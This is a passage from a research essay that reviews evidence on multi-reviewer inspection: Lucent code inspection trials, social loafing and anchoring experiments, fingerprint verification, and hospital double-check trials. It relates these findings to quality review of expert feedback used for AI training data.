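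Small numbers also make the lack of overlap less puzzling. At the typical rate of 12 defects per thousand lines, a 300-line piece yields three or four defects. Reviewers first noticed about 30% of all defects in the meeting, which leaves two or three for the private lists. If a piece contains ten equally visible defects and two reviewers each find two at random, their lists will have nothing in common 62% of the time. On this reading, the reviewers found different defects because each found so few, and most of the defects may have gone unnoticed.

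Porter and colleagues compared the number of defects found under each arrangement, but they couldn't give a detection rate for any of them because they didn't know how many defects the code contained. They tried to estimate the total with capture-recapture but gave up because the method needs some defects that two reviewers both found. They also planned to follow the code through testing and use, but that would take years and would still miss faults that never caused trouble.

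Boodoo and colleagues also doubt that the trial could have revealed a difference between two and four reviewers. They simulated experiments in which teams of four really were better. A standard test detected the difference 58% of the time with five teams of each size and 96% of the time with ten. Although Lucent had more inspections than this, 26 by pairs and 13 by teams of four, its researchers had only the number of defects found per thousand lines, which depends on the quality of the code as well as the skill of the reviewers. The simulated experiments compared the share of defects that each team found, which removes the effect of some documents having more defects than others.

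The trial is therefore weak evidence that a third and fourth reviewer add nothing, but better evidence that any contribution they make is small compared with the other factors that affect how many defects an inspection finds.

### Who reviews, and what they report

The same group reanalysed the 88 inspections to identify those other factors. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) fitted a statistical model to the number of defects found. Three factors explained about half of the variation: the size of the piece of code, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and whether two particular reviewers were present. Once the model included the first three, the number of reviewers per team, the number of teams and the repair rule had no significant effect. Porter and Votta report that team size, number of teams and repair rule together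 explain 3% of the variation.

The two reviewers accounted for more than eight times as much of the variation as all three features of the arrangement together. That figure is probably too high, because a search procedure picked them as the most influential of 11 people, and such a search tends to favour people whose results were extreme by luck. The reanalysis also weakens the finding that two reviewers did better than one. One of the two influential reviewers never did a solo inspection, so the single reviewers' worse results may partly reflect who they were.

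Reviewers differed in how they reviewed as well as in skill. Some raised few points. Two raised many, most of which were rejected at the meeting, and others wrote long lists that turned out to be about style. Preparation time was only weakly correlated with defects found (0.26), and even that correlation is hard to interpret because a person who keeps finding defects will also keep reading.

Of the points that remained after the meetings, 18% were true defects, 60% concerned readability or coding standards, and 22% led to no change. Only 13% of the points on the lists that reviewers brought to the meetings were true defects. Porter and colleagues observed that most of the style points came from reviewers who preferred different conventions, and that some reviewers always raised such points while others never did.

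The number of comments reviewers make is a poor measure of how well review works. After the first three months of the Lucent project, the number of true defects found per inspection fell, but the number of points raised did not. A manager who tracked only the comments would have missed the decline. Expert feedback projects that report how many changes their reviewers requested, as *OfficeTown* did, have the same problem.

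### Larger numbers of reviewers

Other researchers have tried far more reviewers than Lucent could. Boodoo and colleagues had 16 professional programmers work alone to search an 18-page design for a shop's sales system. The design had 19 known defects, some left over from writing the document and some planted. The researchers then combined the programmers' lists to simulate every possible team of two to 15 people. Each additional person raised the typical number of defects found, but by a little less than the person before.

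That result follows partly from the method, since adding another list to a merged list can never shorten it. A simulated team has no meeting where correct reports can get lost, and no member reads less carefully because others are reading too. The merged lists show what extra reviewers could contribute if working together caused no such losses.

Boodoo and colleagues' more useful contribution is a way to decide when to stop adding people. They measure the saving from review as

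share of defects found × (1 − r / L),

where r is the cost of finding one defect in review and L is the cost of finding and fixing it later. Another reviewer raises the first factor, but also raises r, because much of what that person finds is already on the list. Suppose a pair finds 10 of 19 defects at a cost of six minutes each, and each would have cost 30 minutes later. The review then saves 42% of the later cost. In their data, when a late defect cost five times what an average reviewer spent on finding one, the best team size was eight. With a two-hour meeting for everyone it dropped to five. A pair was the best choice only if late defects were cheap.

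In a related method, N-fold inspection, several complete teams inspect the same document, and one moderator then merges their lists and removes duplicates. Boodoo and colleagues describe the main test, a 1992 experiment by Schneider, Martin and Tsai in which 27 graduate students formed nine teams of three and inspected the same set of user requirements. The average team found 35% of the faults, and the nine teams together found 78%.

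Nine teams together found more than twice as many faults as one team, but this took nine times the work and fell well short of what the product formula predicted. If each team had an independent 35% chance of finding each fault, nine teams would have missed 2% of the faults. They missed 22%, about as many as three or four independent teams would have missed. The difficulty model predicts this shortfall when some faults are much harder to see than others. At Lucent, each reviewer found very little, and reviewers rarely found the same faults. Here, each team found about a third of the faults, and the teams often found the same ones.

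### What a meeting adds

Reviewers who disagree, or who have read separately, often meet to settle a final list of faults. Researchers have long argued over whether these meetings find new faults. Votta reported that only about 5% of the faults in design inspections at AT&T first came up in the meeting. In the Lucent trial the figure was 30%, close to the 25% that the software engineer Watts Humphrey had reported.

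Porter and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prepare more thoroughly for a design, where mistakes are more damaging, or that the larger teams at design inspections left less to discover. In *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, McCarthy, Porter and colleagues looked for the reason in how people worked. High gains were associated with particular developers, whichever team they were on. Some AT&T developers told the researchers that they searched for faults before the meeting and used it to report them. Others said they only familiarised themselves with the code beforehand and searched for faults during the meeting. Reviewers who work the second way produce large "meeting gains" simply because they postponed the search.

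McCarthy and colleagues also used their notes on the Lucent meetings to trace how people found new faults in 40% of the inspections. Only 30% of those faults came from a visible discussion. In the other cases, someone may just have noticed the fault on a second look at the code, which they could have done at their desk.

To test this idea, they ran an experiment in the spring of 1995 with 21 graduate students in teams of three. The students inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors water levels, with 42 known faults, and one for a car's cruise control, with 26. Every team had two sessions of up to two and a half hours per document. Some teams read the document in the first session without noting faults and searched for them together in the second. Others searched alone first and then met. The rest searched alone in both sessions, and the researchers merged their lists of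 faults.

| Share of known faults found | Water level | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Read alone, then search together | 38% | 15% |
| Search alone, then meet | 29% | 23% |
| Search alone twice | 47% | 42% |

These averages come from 13 team results, so the exact percentages mean little. Porter and Votta report that the pattern held up after further runs with 27 professional developers. Teams without a meeting found more faults. The difference arose in the second session, since everyone who searched alone in the first had done equally well. The researchers found no particular faults that meetings were better at catching.

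*Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) describes a similar experiment with undergraduates, which compared groups that searched together with people who worked alone and pooled their lists. Boodoo and colleagues report that the groups took more effort and found no more defects, but raised fewer false alarms. Participants also felt more confident in the result after a meeting, which is a doubtful benefit if the meeting has not found more errors.

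A meeting can also lose correct reports, because a reviewer may forget one, fail to explain it, or let a colleague talk them out of it. McCarthy and colleagues measured such losses at about 5% in the teams whose members searched alone and then met. Boodoo and colleagues mention that in industry a few weeks can pass between the reading and the meeting, which would make forgetting more likely.

Meetings therefore seem to be better at deciding whether a suspected error is real than at finding new ones. Ma and colleagues used adjudication for the first purpose when grading proofs, since the two experts talked only when their scores differed by more than one point. But a discussion that starts from a disagreement can't help with a flaw that both experts missed. The money would be better spent on more private reading to find those flaws. These experiments don't settle who should do that reading,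 because the students who searched twice benefited from rereading a document they already knew. Some of the benefit that developers credit to a second reviewer may come from the second look, which the original annotator could also provide.

### Giving reviewers different jobs

If reviewers with the same instructions tend to miss the same faults, a project can give each of them something different to look for. Porter and Votta summarise an experiment they published with Victor Basili in 1995. They recruited 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers and formed 23 teams of three, each of which inspected two requirements documents. Some reviewers had no guidance, some had a checklist of common faults, and some had a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of fault, with a different class for each member of the team.

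Teams with scenarios found a larger share of the faults. Their members found more of the faults that their own scenario covered and no fewer of the rest, so a narrow task did not seem to make them miss other problems. Reviewers with a checklist did no better than reviewers with no aid. The checklist result matters for expert feedback, where the usual aid is a list of criteria. A checklist gives reviewers questions but often no method for answering them. People also usually write checklists from past errors, so they offer little help with new kinds of error.

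The evidence for scenarios is mixed, though. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) mentions two student experiments that did not reproduce the advantage, possibly because the students had too much to learn at once. A combined analysis of five experiments favoured scenarios, but with a wide margin of uncertainty.

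Laitenberger and colleagues tested a variant called perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer reads a document from the point of view of someone who will have to use it. They recruited 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany, who worked in pairs. One member of each pair read the code as an analyst and the other as a tester. Both had to produce something as they read, such as a diagram of how the parts of the program call each other, a description of what a function does or a set of test cases. Every pair also reviewed a different piece of code with an ordinary checklist, and half of the pairs used the checklist first. The six pieces of code came from working Bosch systems. An experienced developer, sometimes the person who had written the code, had put between eight and 16 typical defects into each piece.

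Pairs found between 58% and 78% of the defects on average, depending on the method and the round, which is within the 50% to 90% that advocates of inspection had claimed. In all three rounds, pairs found more defects with separate perspectives than with the checklist, by roughly 13, 9 and 15 percentage points. The second difference could have been due to chance, but the three together are very unlikely to be. Reading from a perspective also took less time per defect found.

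This is the most encouraging result in the inspection literature for anyone designing a second layer, but it does not show that dividing the labour caused the improvement. The perspective readers had different roles, but they also had to build something from the code instead of just reading it. Two testers might have done just as well as an analyst and a tester. The planted defects were also findable. Across all the pairs, the perspective readers together found every defect in three of the pieces of code and all but one in each of the others. The code therefore contained almost none of the defects that every reviewer misses, which made up a fifth of the total in the N-fold experiment.

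The three rounds at Bosch also had the same researchers and the same trainer, which makes their results more likely to agree. Runeson, Stefik and Andrews (2014), in *Variation Factors in the Design and Analysis of Replicated Controlled Experiments*, cite a survey of 133 replications in software engineering. Researchers who repeated their own experiments confirmed the original result 82% of the time, while other researchers fully confirmed it 26% of the time and partly confirmed it another 28%.

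Runeson and colleagues give the example of three experiments that compared reading code with testing it. In the first, the two methods differed in how many defects people found but not significantly in how fast they found them. The same researchers made the second experiment as similar as possible to the first, but this time the methods differed in speed and not in the number of defects found. A different group ran the third with other programs and adapted versions of the methods, and the method that had done better in the first two did worse. Small changes in the task can reverse the ranking, so a project that wants to pair two methods should test them on its own material before assuming that they complement each other.

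### Review without a compiler

At Lucent, code had to compile without warnings before review, and its authors often tested it as well, so reviewers never saw many of the simplest errors. A specialist's answer to a legal or medical question usually gets no such checks. Its first reviewer therefore has more easy errors to catch and should show a higher detection rate than an equally skilled code reviewer. The second reviewer doesn't have this advantage, because the first has already removed the easy errors.

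The Lucent researchers could also separate true defects from matters of taste, because a true defect would make the program malfunction. Without that test, it would have been much harder to tell the 18% of points that mattered from the 60% about style. Reviewers of a consultant's report or an essay have no such test. They can spend most of their effort on wording, and the author can't easily show that a requested change is unnecessary.

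A missed fault in a program may eventually cause a crash, from which the company learns that its review failed and sometimes what it overlooked. A wrong grade in a training set makes the model slightly worse, but nobody traces the harm back to that grade. This makes it hard to use Boodoo and colleagues' formula for the best number of reviewers, because the formula depends on the later cost of a missed error, which a developer buying expert feedback seldom knows.

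However, the scenario and N-fold experiments, and McCarthy and colleagues' comparison of teams with and without meetings, used requirements documents, which people can't run and can only read and think about. Of the material studied in this literature, requirements are the most similar to expert feedback, so these experiments' results on private reading and shared blind spots have the best chance of carrying over. The main reservation is that many participants were students who knew little about the subject.

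Perspective-based reading can also work without a computer. A reviewer of a proof can try to build a counterexample to each lemma, and a reviewer of a financial model can recalculate a few figures from the source documents. In each case, a colleague can also read the work for its argument. The reviewer and the colleague then each have to produce evidence that they engaged with the content, which a checklist approval does not provide.

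The other obvious improvement is to choose reviewers more carefully, since at Lucent who read the code mattered far more than how many people did. A short trial on work with known errors would measure reviewing skill more directly than OpenAI's approach for GDPval, which was to promote good task writers. It would also cost less than adding another layer of review to the whole project.

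## Experiments on how a second reviewer behaves

Someone who reviews well alone may review worse when a colleague is checking the same work. That might explain why two pairs of reviewers at Lucent did no better than one pair, but the Lucent data were too noisy to test it. Psychologists can test it in the laboratory by controlling what each reviewer knows about the other and measuring how long each one looks at an item.

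The experiments cover two separate problems, social loafing and anchoring. Social loafing can occur in both blind and open review, because the reviewer only has to know that someone else is also checking. Anchoring can occur only if the reviewer sees the other person's judgement, and it can affect a reviewer who is working as hard as ever.

### Two people sharing one task

Research on social loafing began with rope pulling. In 1913, Ringelmann reported that people pulled 7% below their potential in pairs, 15% below in threes and 51% below in groups of eight, according to *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016). Poor coordination could explain part of that loss, but in 1974 Ingham and colleagues found that people also pulled less hard when they were alone and only believed that others were pulling with them.

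In Karau and Williams's (1993) explanation of loafing, people work on a shared task to the extent that they think their own effort will affect a result they care about. They loaf more when nobody can tell who did what, when their partner is good at the task, or when both partners do the same thing. Someone who cares about the result and expects a weak partner may work harder than usual, which psychologists call social compensation.

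In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) looked for loafing in a job closer to review. They had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants ordered supplies, exchanged coolant and watched an automatic controller. They could verify each of the controller's 144 diagnoses by opening two readings. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner at the next desk was watching the same controller and that only their joint result would count.

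People working alone fully verified 112 diagnoses on average, and those with a partner verified 85, a quarter fewer. The gap grew during the session, as people with partners checked slightly less and people alone checked slightly more. Together, the two partners verified 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than one person alone. If both had worked as hard as someone alone and chosen their checks independently, they would have verified about 137.

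The controller in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured only checking. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) also measured how many failures people found. Participants who shared the monitoring task and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than those of individuals.

A 25% loss does not usually cancel the benefit of a partner. If someone working alone finds 70% of failures, each loafing partner finds 52.5%, and together they find 77% if their misses are independent. The pair finds only as many failures as one person working alone when that person finds about 89%. So either people working alone already found nearly all the failures, or partners tended to miss the same ones, or the experiments were too small to show a modest gain.

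Other pairs in the same study expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards. Each member checked as much as a person working alone and found about as many failures, so the pairs did better than individuals. This remedy takes little effort, since the participants only had to expect the feedback. An annotation project could do the same by recording who approved each item and telling reviewers how many seeded errors they caught. If it records only the final label, nobody can tell which reviewer was careless.

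McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare: two on aviation, three on chemical manufacturing, and four on proofreading or visual search. None found that two people detected errors better than one. Bertović describes an earlier experiment on simulated flights in which two-person crews were no better than individuals at noticing problems that an automatic aid had failed to report.

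### One reviewer after another

In layered review, people usually check the work in turn, so the second person can see how good the first one is. Conte and Jacobs (1997) studied this with a document containing 12 errors. According to the summary in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), the second person spent less time and missed more errors when the first person was highly reliable, but not when the first person was less reliable.

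Cymek and Manzey (2022) compared blind and open review in a simulated chemical plant, where people checked the quality of products while doing two other tasks. In blind review, neither the first nor the second checker loafed. In open review, the second checkers saw that their partner made almost no mistakes, and they checked less and less as time went on. They missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone, and they didn't put the saved effort into their other tasks. Even so, pairs checked more products and found more defects than individuals in both blind and open review.

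Cymek (2024) then removed the competing tasks. Participants looked for the letter E in 320 grainy images resembling mammograms, some of which contained a misleading F. A tenth of the images contained targets, 36 in total. Everything was blurred except a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so Cymek could measure how much of each image they inspected. Cymek also used a coloured frame to encourage them to hurry.

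In the blind experiment, 60 people worked alone or as the first or second member of a pair. Pair members saw none of their partner's marks and knew that only the joint result would count. Neither the first nor the second members loafed. They spent as long on each image as people working alone, covered as much of it, and found at least as many targets.

The open experiment had 57 participants. Second inspectors saw red squares around targets and believed that their partner had put them there, but Cymek had scripted them. The squares marked every target in the first 240 images, so the second inspectors had nothing left to find. In the last 80 images, none of the nine targets was marked, as if a reliable colleague had suddenly become tired or distracted.

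| | Blind: targets found | Open: targets found in last quarter | Open: seconds per image | Open: false alarms in 320 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40% | 36% | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 50% | 44% | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector | 46% | 34% | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| Pair combined | 71% | 67% | 16.0 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors in the open experiment spent 21% less time on each image than first inspectors, but only 8% less than people working alone. The 8% difference could be chance, so by the usual definition they did not loaf. Much of the 21% gap arose because first inspectors took longer than people working alone, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. First inspectors may have taken longer because they expected a colleague to see their marks. Second inspectors also found about as many of the unmarked targets as people working alone, but with 19 people in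 each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in detection.

Open review therefore clearly reduced the second person's effort in the 2022 experiment but had a much weaker effect here. Cymek suggests that the competing tasks explain the difference, since people may be quicker to rely on a partner when they are busy. That explanation needs a direct test because the studies also differed in other ways. In 2022, the first checker's alert concerned a whole product, while the red squares here showed exactly where the targets were.

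Pairs found far more than individuals in both of Cymek's experiments, unlike pairs in the earlier studies that McMullan and colleagues reviewed. But Cymek's pairs also spent about twice as long on each image, and no one working alone inspected the images twice, so some of the benefit may have come from the second look, as in McCarthy and colleagues' experiment.

The task also favored pairs. Multiplying the two members' individual miss rates predicts that a pair would find about 73% of the target letters in the blind experiment and 63% in the open one, close to the actual 71% and 67%. This suggests that the letters were about equally hard to find. Errors in proofs or legal opinions probably vary more in difficulty, so a second reviewer would add less.

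The open pairs were also partly artificial. Cymek combined the first inspectors' marks with those of second inspectors who had seen only the scripted squares. The second inspectors therefore could not delete a real partner's false alarms, although that is one of the main reasons for showing a second reviewer the first one's findings. Real open pairs might have had fewer than 4.3 false alarms.

### When the first report has obvious faults

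Loafing is most likely when the partner is highly reliable. Bertović ran experiments on what happens when the first report is poor. The participants, most of them trainees in materials testing, looked for flaws in ultrasonic images of copper canisters for storing spent nuclear fuel.

In one experiment, 29 people evaluated the same images twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would repeat the task after them. Their results did not differ. However, they missed only about one of the 37 flaws each time, so more effort could hardly have improved their results. They may also have noticed that the two tasks were identical.

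In the other experiment, 55 people checked a finished report that contained 13 errors: three missing flaws, eight wrong sizes and two false alarms. Bertović told some of them that the first inspector had years of experience, expecting them to trust the report and check it less carefully, but this made no difference. Participants in both groups tended to rate their own work above the first inspector's.

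The checkers ended with fewer missed flaws and false alarms than the report they had received, but just as many wrong sizes. A checker can see on the image that a mark is missing, but may not notice a wrong size without measuring the flaw again. The experiment shows that open review can improve a poor report. Bertović interprets the improvement as social compensation for a weak partner, but the experiment had no comparison with people working alone, so it can't show whether the checkers worked unusually hard.

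Mayer and Kimmerle (2025) also found that reputation had little effect, in *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration*. People revised earlier participants' judgements and were told something about those participants. In an experiment with 538 people, the earlier participant's expertise had no detectable effect. In another with 878, the effect was smaller than the researchers considered meaningful.

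Second reviewers seem to respond more to the quality of the work in front of them than to its author's credentials. A project can't keep them alert just by hiding who did the first review, because they will soon see that it is good, and the better it is, the more tempted they will be to trust it.

### Comments that remind and marks that mislead

Seeing a colleague's findings can also improve a reviewer's work. Software companies now often use review tools that immediately show each reviewer's comments to the others. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli tested whether such comments narrow the next reviewer's attention in *Primers or Reminders?* (2020). They recruited 85 developers, nearly three quarters of whom had at least three years' professional experience.

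Each developer reviewed one of two short pieces of code containing three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half saw a comment that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. Spadini and colleagues expected these developers to find the other similar bug more often and the bug of the other type less often.

In one piece of code, the comment was about an unusual type of bug, a failure to check whether a value passed to a function was missing. Reviewers rarely look for this because they assume another part of the program has already checked. In the other, the comment was about an ordinary logic error.

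| Developers who found the bug | Saw the comment | Saw no comment |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual type: the similar bug | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| Unusual type: the different bug | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Ordinary type: the similar bug | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Ordinary type: the different bug | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment about the unusual bug raised the share of developers who found another bug of that type from 12% to 62%. The comment about the ordinary bug made no significant difference, presumably because developers were already looking for that type. Neither comment made developers significantly less likely to find the bug of a different type. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments are useful reminders and that developers have no reason to hide them.

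The evidence that comments do no harm is weaker than the evidence that they help. Across both pieces of code, 63% of developers who saw a comment found the different bug, compared with 71% of those who didn't. The difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out moderate harm.

More importantly, the comment always correctly reported a fault. The experiment therefore supports telling a second reviewer that the first one found a wrong unit conversion, because the second may then look for others. It doesn't show what happens when the second reviewer learns that a colleague found nothing wrong.

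*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) came closer to that case. In the experiment, 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half of them worked alone. The others saw marks left by a robot arm that they believed had inspected the boards first. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter five defects were unmarked.

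People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, while people who had seen the robot's marks found 3.3. Both groups spent the same amount of time on the boards, uncovered about the same area and said they had worked hard. The people with the robot apparently looked at the defects without noticing them. A manager who measured reviewers' effort by their time on each item would therefore have missed the problem.

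The result is statistically fragile because it is significant only on a one-sided test. The robot's marks also left people with nothing to find for 240 boards, and people tend to overlook things they rarely encounter. Their lapse may therefore have come partly from that long run, and not only from trust in the robot. In practice, a reliable first reviewer also leaves the second with little to find.

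Annotators who see a suggested label before choosing their own, as in *AdvancedMathBench*, are in a similar position. Telling them not to trust the suggestion may not be enough, since the loss in the robot experiment occurred even though the students had instructions to find missed defects and remove wrong marks.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, an experiment on simulated cancer searches, found that people missed the fewest cancers when a computer had marked the right place, more when its mark was wrong, and the most when it had made no mark. Marks can improve the average result while people still do worst on the errors that the first check missed.

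### Blind and open checks in professional work

The laboratory studies used students or trainees and artificial partners, so evidence from professionals doing their usual work would help. In many breast cancer screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. Cymek (2024) cites a Dutch study from 2015 that compared blind and open double reading. Blind reading detected slightly more cancers but also produced slightly more false alarms.

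This would be expected if seeing the first reading makes the second radiologist more cautious about disagreeing. It also resembles Cymek's laboratory result, in which second inspectors who saw their partner's marks raised few false alarms of their own. But the Dutch study did not measure effort, so it can't distinguish anchoring from loafing. Evidence on whether a second reader helps is mixed. Cymek mentions studies that found slightly more cancers detected, one that found no difference, and one in which the false alarms outweighed the extra cancers found.

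Forensic scientists have a similar debate about fingerprints. When one examiner decides that a print from a crime scene matches a suspect, another verifies the decision. In open verification, the second examiner knows the first's conclusion, which could make a false match look convincing. OSAC (2025), a US body that develops forensic standards, stated that no complete, well-designed and published study had compared the benefits and drawbacks of blind and open verification. It knew of one attempt, from 2021, which remained unpublished.

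The evidence on false matches is fairly reassuring. *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?*, a talk about a study by working examiners, reports that the team sent wrong identifications through the regular verification process to other examiners, who caught every one. If they knew the original conclusion, it did not mislead them. But a verifier who receives a claimed match has something specific to test, because the two prints must agree in detail.

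A verifier has much less to test when an examiner misses a match. Black (2012) surveyed 56 forensic agencies and found that nearly all of them verified every identification. They were less likely to verify decisions that a print did not match, was inconclusive or was not usable. Yet false identifications were a minority of technical errors. Missed or wrongly excluded matches and wrong "inconclusive" or "no value" decisions were more common. The agencies therefore concentrated their checks on the decisions that contained fewer of the errors, though they may have good reasons for this, since a false match can send an innocent person to prison.

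A feedback project makes the same choice if its second reviewers examine only items the first reviewer flagged. Those reviewers can remove false alarms, but they never see the errors the first reviewer missed.

### Checking separately or together

Two people can also check the same work side by side and discuss it as they go. *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) compared this with checking separately. In a 32-minute simulation, 198 people worked in pairs to identify trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who collaborated.

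The researchers also varied the kind of checking. People were more accurate when they only had to match one piece of information against another than when they had to analyse and combine information. Interruptions had no detectable effect on performance. Most expert feedback requires analysis to check, so reviewers are likely to be less accurate than a test on simple comparisons would suggest.

This result agrees with the experiments on inspection meetings, but it doesn't settle whether sequential review should be blind or open. That is because a collaborating partner can interrupt, persuade or take over the search, while a second reviewer who reads a colleague's written verdict still searches alone.

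### When to show the first verdict

Showing the second reviewer the first reviewer's findings helps most with errors those findings already report. The second reviewer can confirm them quickly, reject false alarms and look for similar mistakes elsewhere. Sharing findings is especially useful when the batch is mostly correct, because false alarms then do the most harm. It also helps when the finding is unusual, as in Spadini and colleagues' experiment.

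But when the first reviewer misses an error, their approval doesn't show the second reviewer where the error is, and it may make the second reviewer less attentive. In the robot experiment, people who had seen the robot's marks missed about twice as many of the unmarked defects as people working alone, even though the robot had marked about 95% of all defects correctly.

The risk depends on how reliable the first reviewer appears. After a visibly poor report, people kept looking and found much of what was missing, but after a long run of correct work they were less likely to notice a lapse. Open review is therefore riskiest in the later layers of a pipeline, where earlier reviewers have already corrected most mistakes. For example, a fifth reviewer on a GDPval task may have seen dozens of sound submissions before a faulty one.

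A project can get some of the benefits of both methods by having the second person record a judgement before seeing the first person's. Bertović explains that German nuclear safety standards require something similar for manual ultrasonic tests of important components. An inspector for the plant owner and another for the authority test the part separately, then discuss their results until they agree closely enough. Ma and colleagues followed the same order when two experts graded a proof.

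This requires a full second reading, and none of these experiments compared it directly with ordinary open review. It also leaves in errors that both people missed. But it lets the second reviewer look for errors without being influenced by an earlier approval, and the two reviewers can still deal with false alarms together.

If a project can't do that for every item, it can hide the first verdict on a random sample and compare how many errors second reviewers find when they can and can't see it. Planting errors among the approved items would show whether reviewers still look for errors their colleague missed.

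## Trials and observation of double checking in hospitals

Medication checking in hospitals is one of the closest real-world tests of layered review. In many hospitals, a nurse may not give a risky drug until a second nurse has checked it. Both nurses are trained and follow a written procedure. The chart usually shows what the patient should get, so researchers can plant a wrong dose or a wrong vial in a simulated ward and count how often nurses catch it. They can also randomly assign medicines to one check or two.

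Hospitals distinguish two kinds of double check. In an "independent" double check, a form of blind review, each nurse separately confirms the patient, drug, dose, route and time, and they compare results only afterwards. Despite the name, the nurses' misses aren't necessarily statistically independent. In a "primed" check, a form of open review, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by holding up a syringe and announcing how much insulin is in it.

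Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, traces double checking to the 1960s, when American hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering. The usual argument for it is the product formula. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) mentions a Canadian calculation that blind double checks would cut a 5% error rate to one in 400 (5% of 5%). In *Independent Double Checks* (2019), the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, takes a 95% detection rate from studies of pharmacy work and calculates that a check could reduce a 10% error rate to 0.5%. But the article also lists studies of other settings, where second checkers found 58% of errors, or as few as 15%.

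### A trial with 82 nurses

Westbrook, who directs a patient safety research centre at Macquarie University in Sydney, led a randomised trial published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in March 2026. The researchers recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals for 41 two-hour simulations, with two nurses in each. The nurses gave sets of medicines containing planted errors, using single checks for some sets and blind double checks for others. The researchers randomised the order of the two methods and the medicine sets. Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to detect an error.

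Single checks found 66.3% of the errors and blind double checks found 77.7%, a difference of 11.4 percentage points, or 17% more errors. After statistical adjustment, double checks found 11% more errors than single checks (ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.21). Applied to the single-check rate, that ratio gives a double-check detection rate of about 74%, a gain of about seven points. The adjusted 11% is close to the raw 11.4 points only by coincidence, because the first is a relative increase and the second is a difference in detection rates.

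Two independent checkers who each miss 33.7% of errors would both miss 11.4% by the product formula, and together they would find 88.6%. The second nurse provided about half of the predicted gain, or a third using the adjusted ratio. Finding 88.6% would have required a ratio of 1.34, well above the top of the confidence interval.

| | Single check | Blind double check | Two statistically independent checks (calculated) |
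|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

The benefit was limited to experienced nurses, whose detection rate with double checking was within four points of the prediction. Early-career nurses did not benefit significantly, and their detection rate was six points lower with a double check than without one. The adjusted ratios were 1.26 for experienced nurses and 0.98 for early-career nurses. Their confidence intervals meet only at 1.11, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, although these are subgroups of a fairly small trial.

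The early-career nurses found more errors than their experienced colleagues when both worked alone, so their results with a partner don't reflect a lack of skill. A feedback project that chose its reviewers by a solo test might therefore pick people who do worse once they have a partner.

### Why the pairs fell short

The researchers measured social loafing by comparing how many errors nurses found alone with how many they found as the first checker in a pair. Early-career nurses found 26% more errors alone, which implies that their detection rate fell from 73% to about 58% when they knew a colleague would check too. In Cymek's laboratory experiment on blind review, by contrast, neither partner loafed.

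Westbrook reports that, across all the nurses, individuals were 10% less likely to detect a planted error when working in a pair than when working alone, although the pairs together still found more errors than nurses working alone.

The shortfall could also arise because the two nurses tend to miss the same errors. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise within one person, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors that the surroundings cause, such as a badly designed label. A second nurse will rarely make the same slip, but the same label can mislead both nurses even if they don't confer.

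The trial's results don't show how much loafing and correlated misses each contributed to the 11-point shortfall. If loafing cut every nurse's detection rate by a tenth, from 66.3% to about 60%, two statistically independent checkers would find 84% of errors. Loafing would then explain about five of the missing points, and correlated misses would explain the other six. But the second checker may have loafed more than the first. If the first found 60% and the pair found 77.7%, the second caught about 45% of the errors that the first missed. This could happen without any correlation if the second checker loafed enough to find only 45% of all errors. It could also happen if the second checker worked as hard as the first but the remaining errors were harder to find.

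To tell loafing from correlated misses, researchers would need the second nurse's record on every planted error, including those the first nurse had already caught. A low detection rate on all errors would suggest loafing, while a low rate only on those the first nurse had missed would suggest correlated misses. Experienced nurses' double checks did nearly as well as statistically independent ones, so the planted errors probably didn't vary so much in difficulty that any two people would miss the same ones. That makes behaviour a more likely explanation for the early-career nurses' shortfall, though their misses could also have been correlated because they had the same gaps in knowledge.

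Blind double checks took about five minutes longer per set of medicines (confidence interval roughly two to eight minutes). The trial didn't test whether one nurse could have used those minutes to check everything twice. ISMP considers a delayed second look by the same person useful when no colleague is available, but says people are better at finding others' errors than their own.

### Different errors, different checks

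*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses with a simulated adult patient. The researchers planted a wrong vial and a wrong dose, and the nurses could detect the dose error from the patient's weight. About half of the pairs gave insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check. The others gave the sedative midazolam, which required one check.

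| Pairs that detected the error | Single-check drug | Double-check drug |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |

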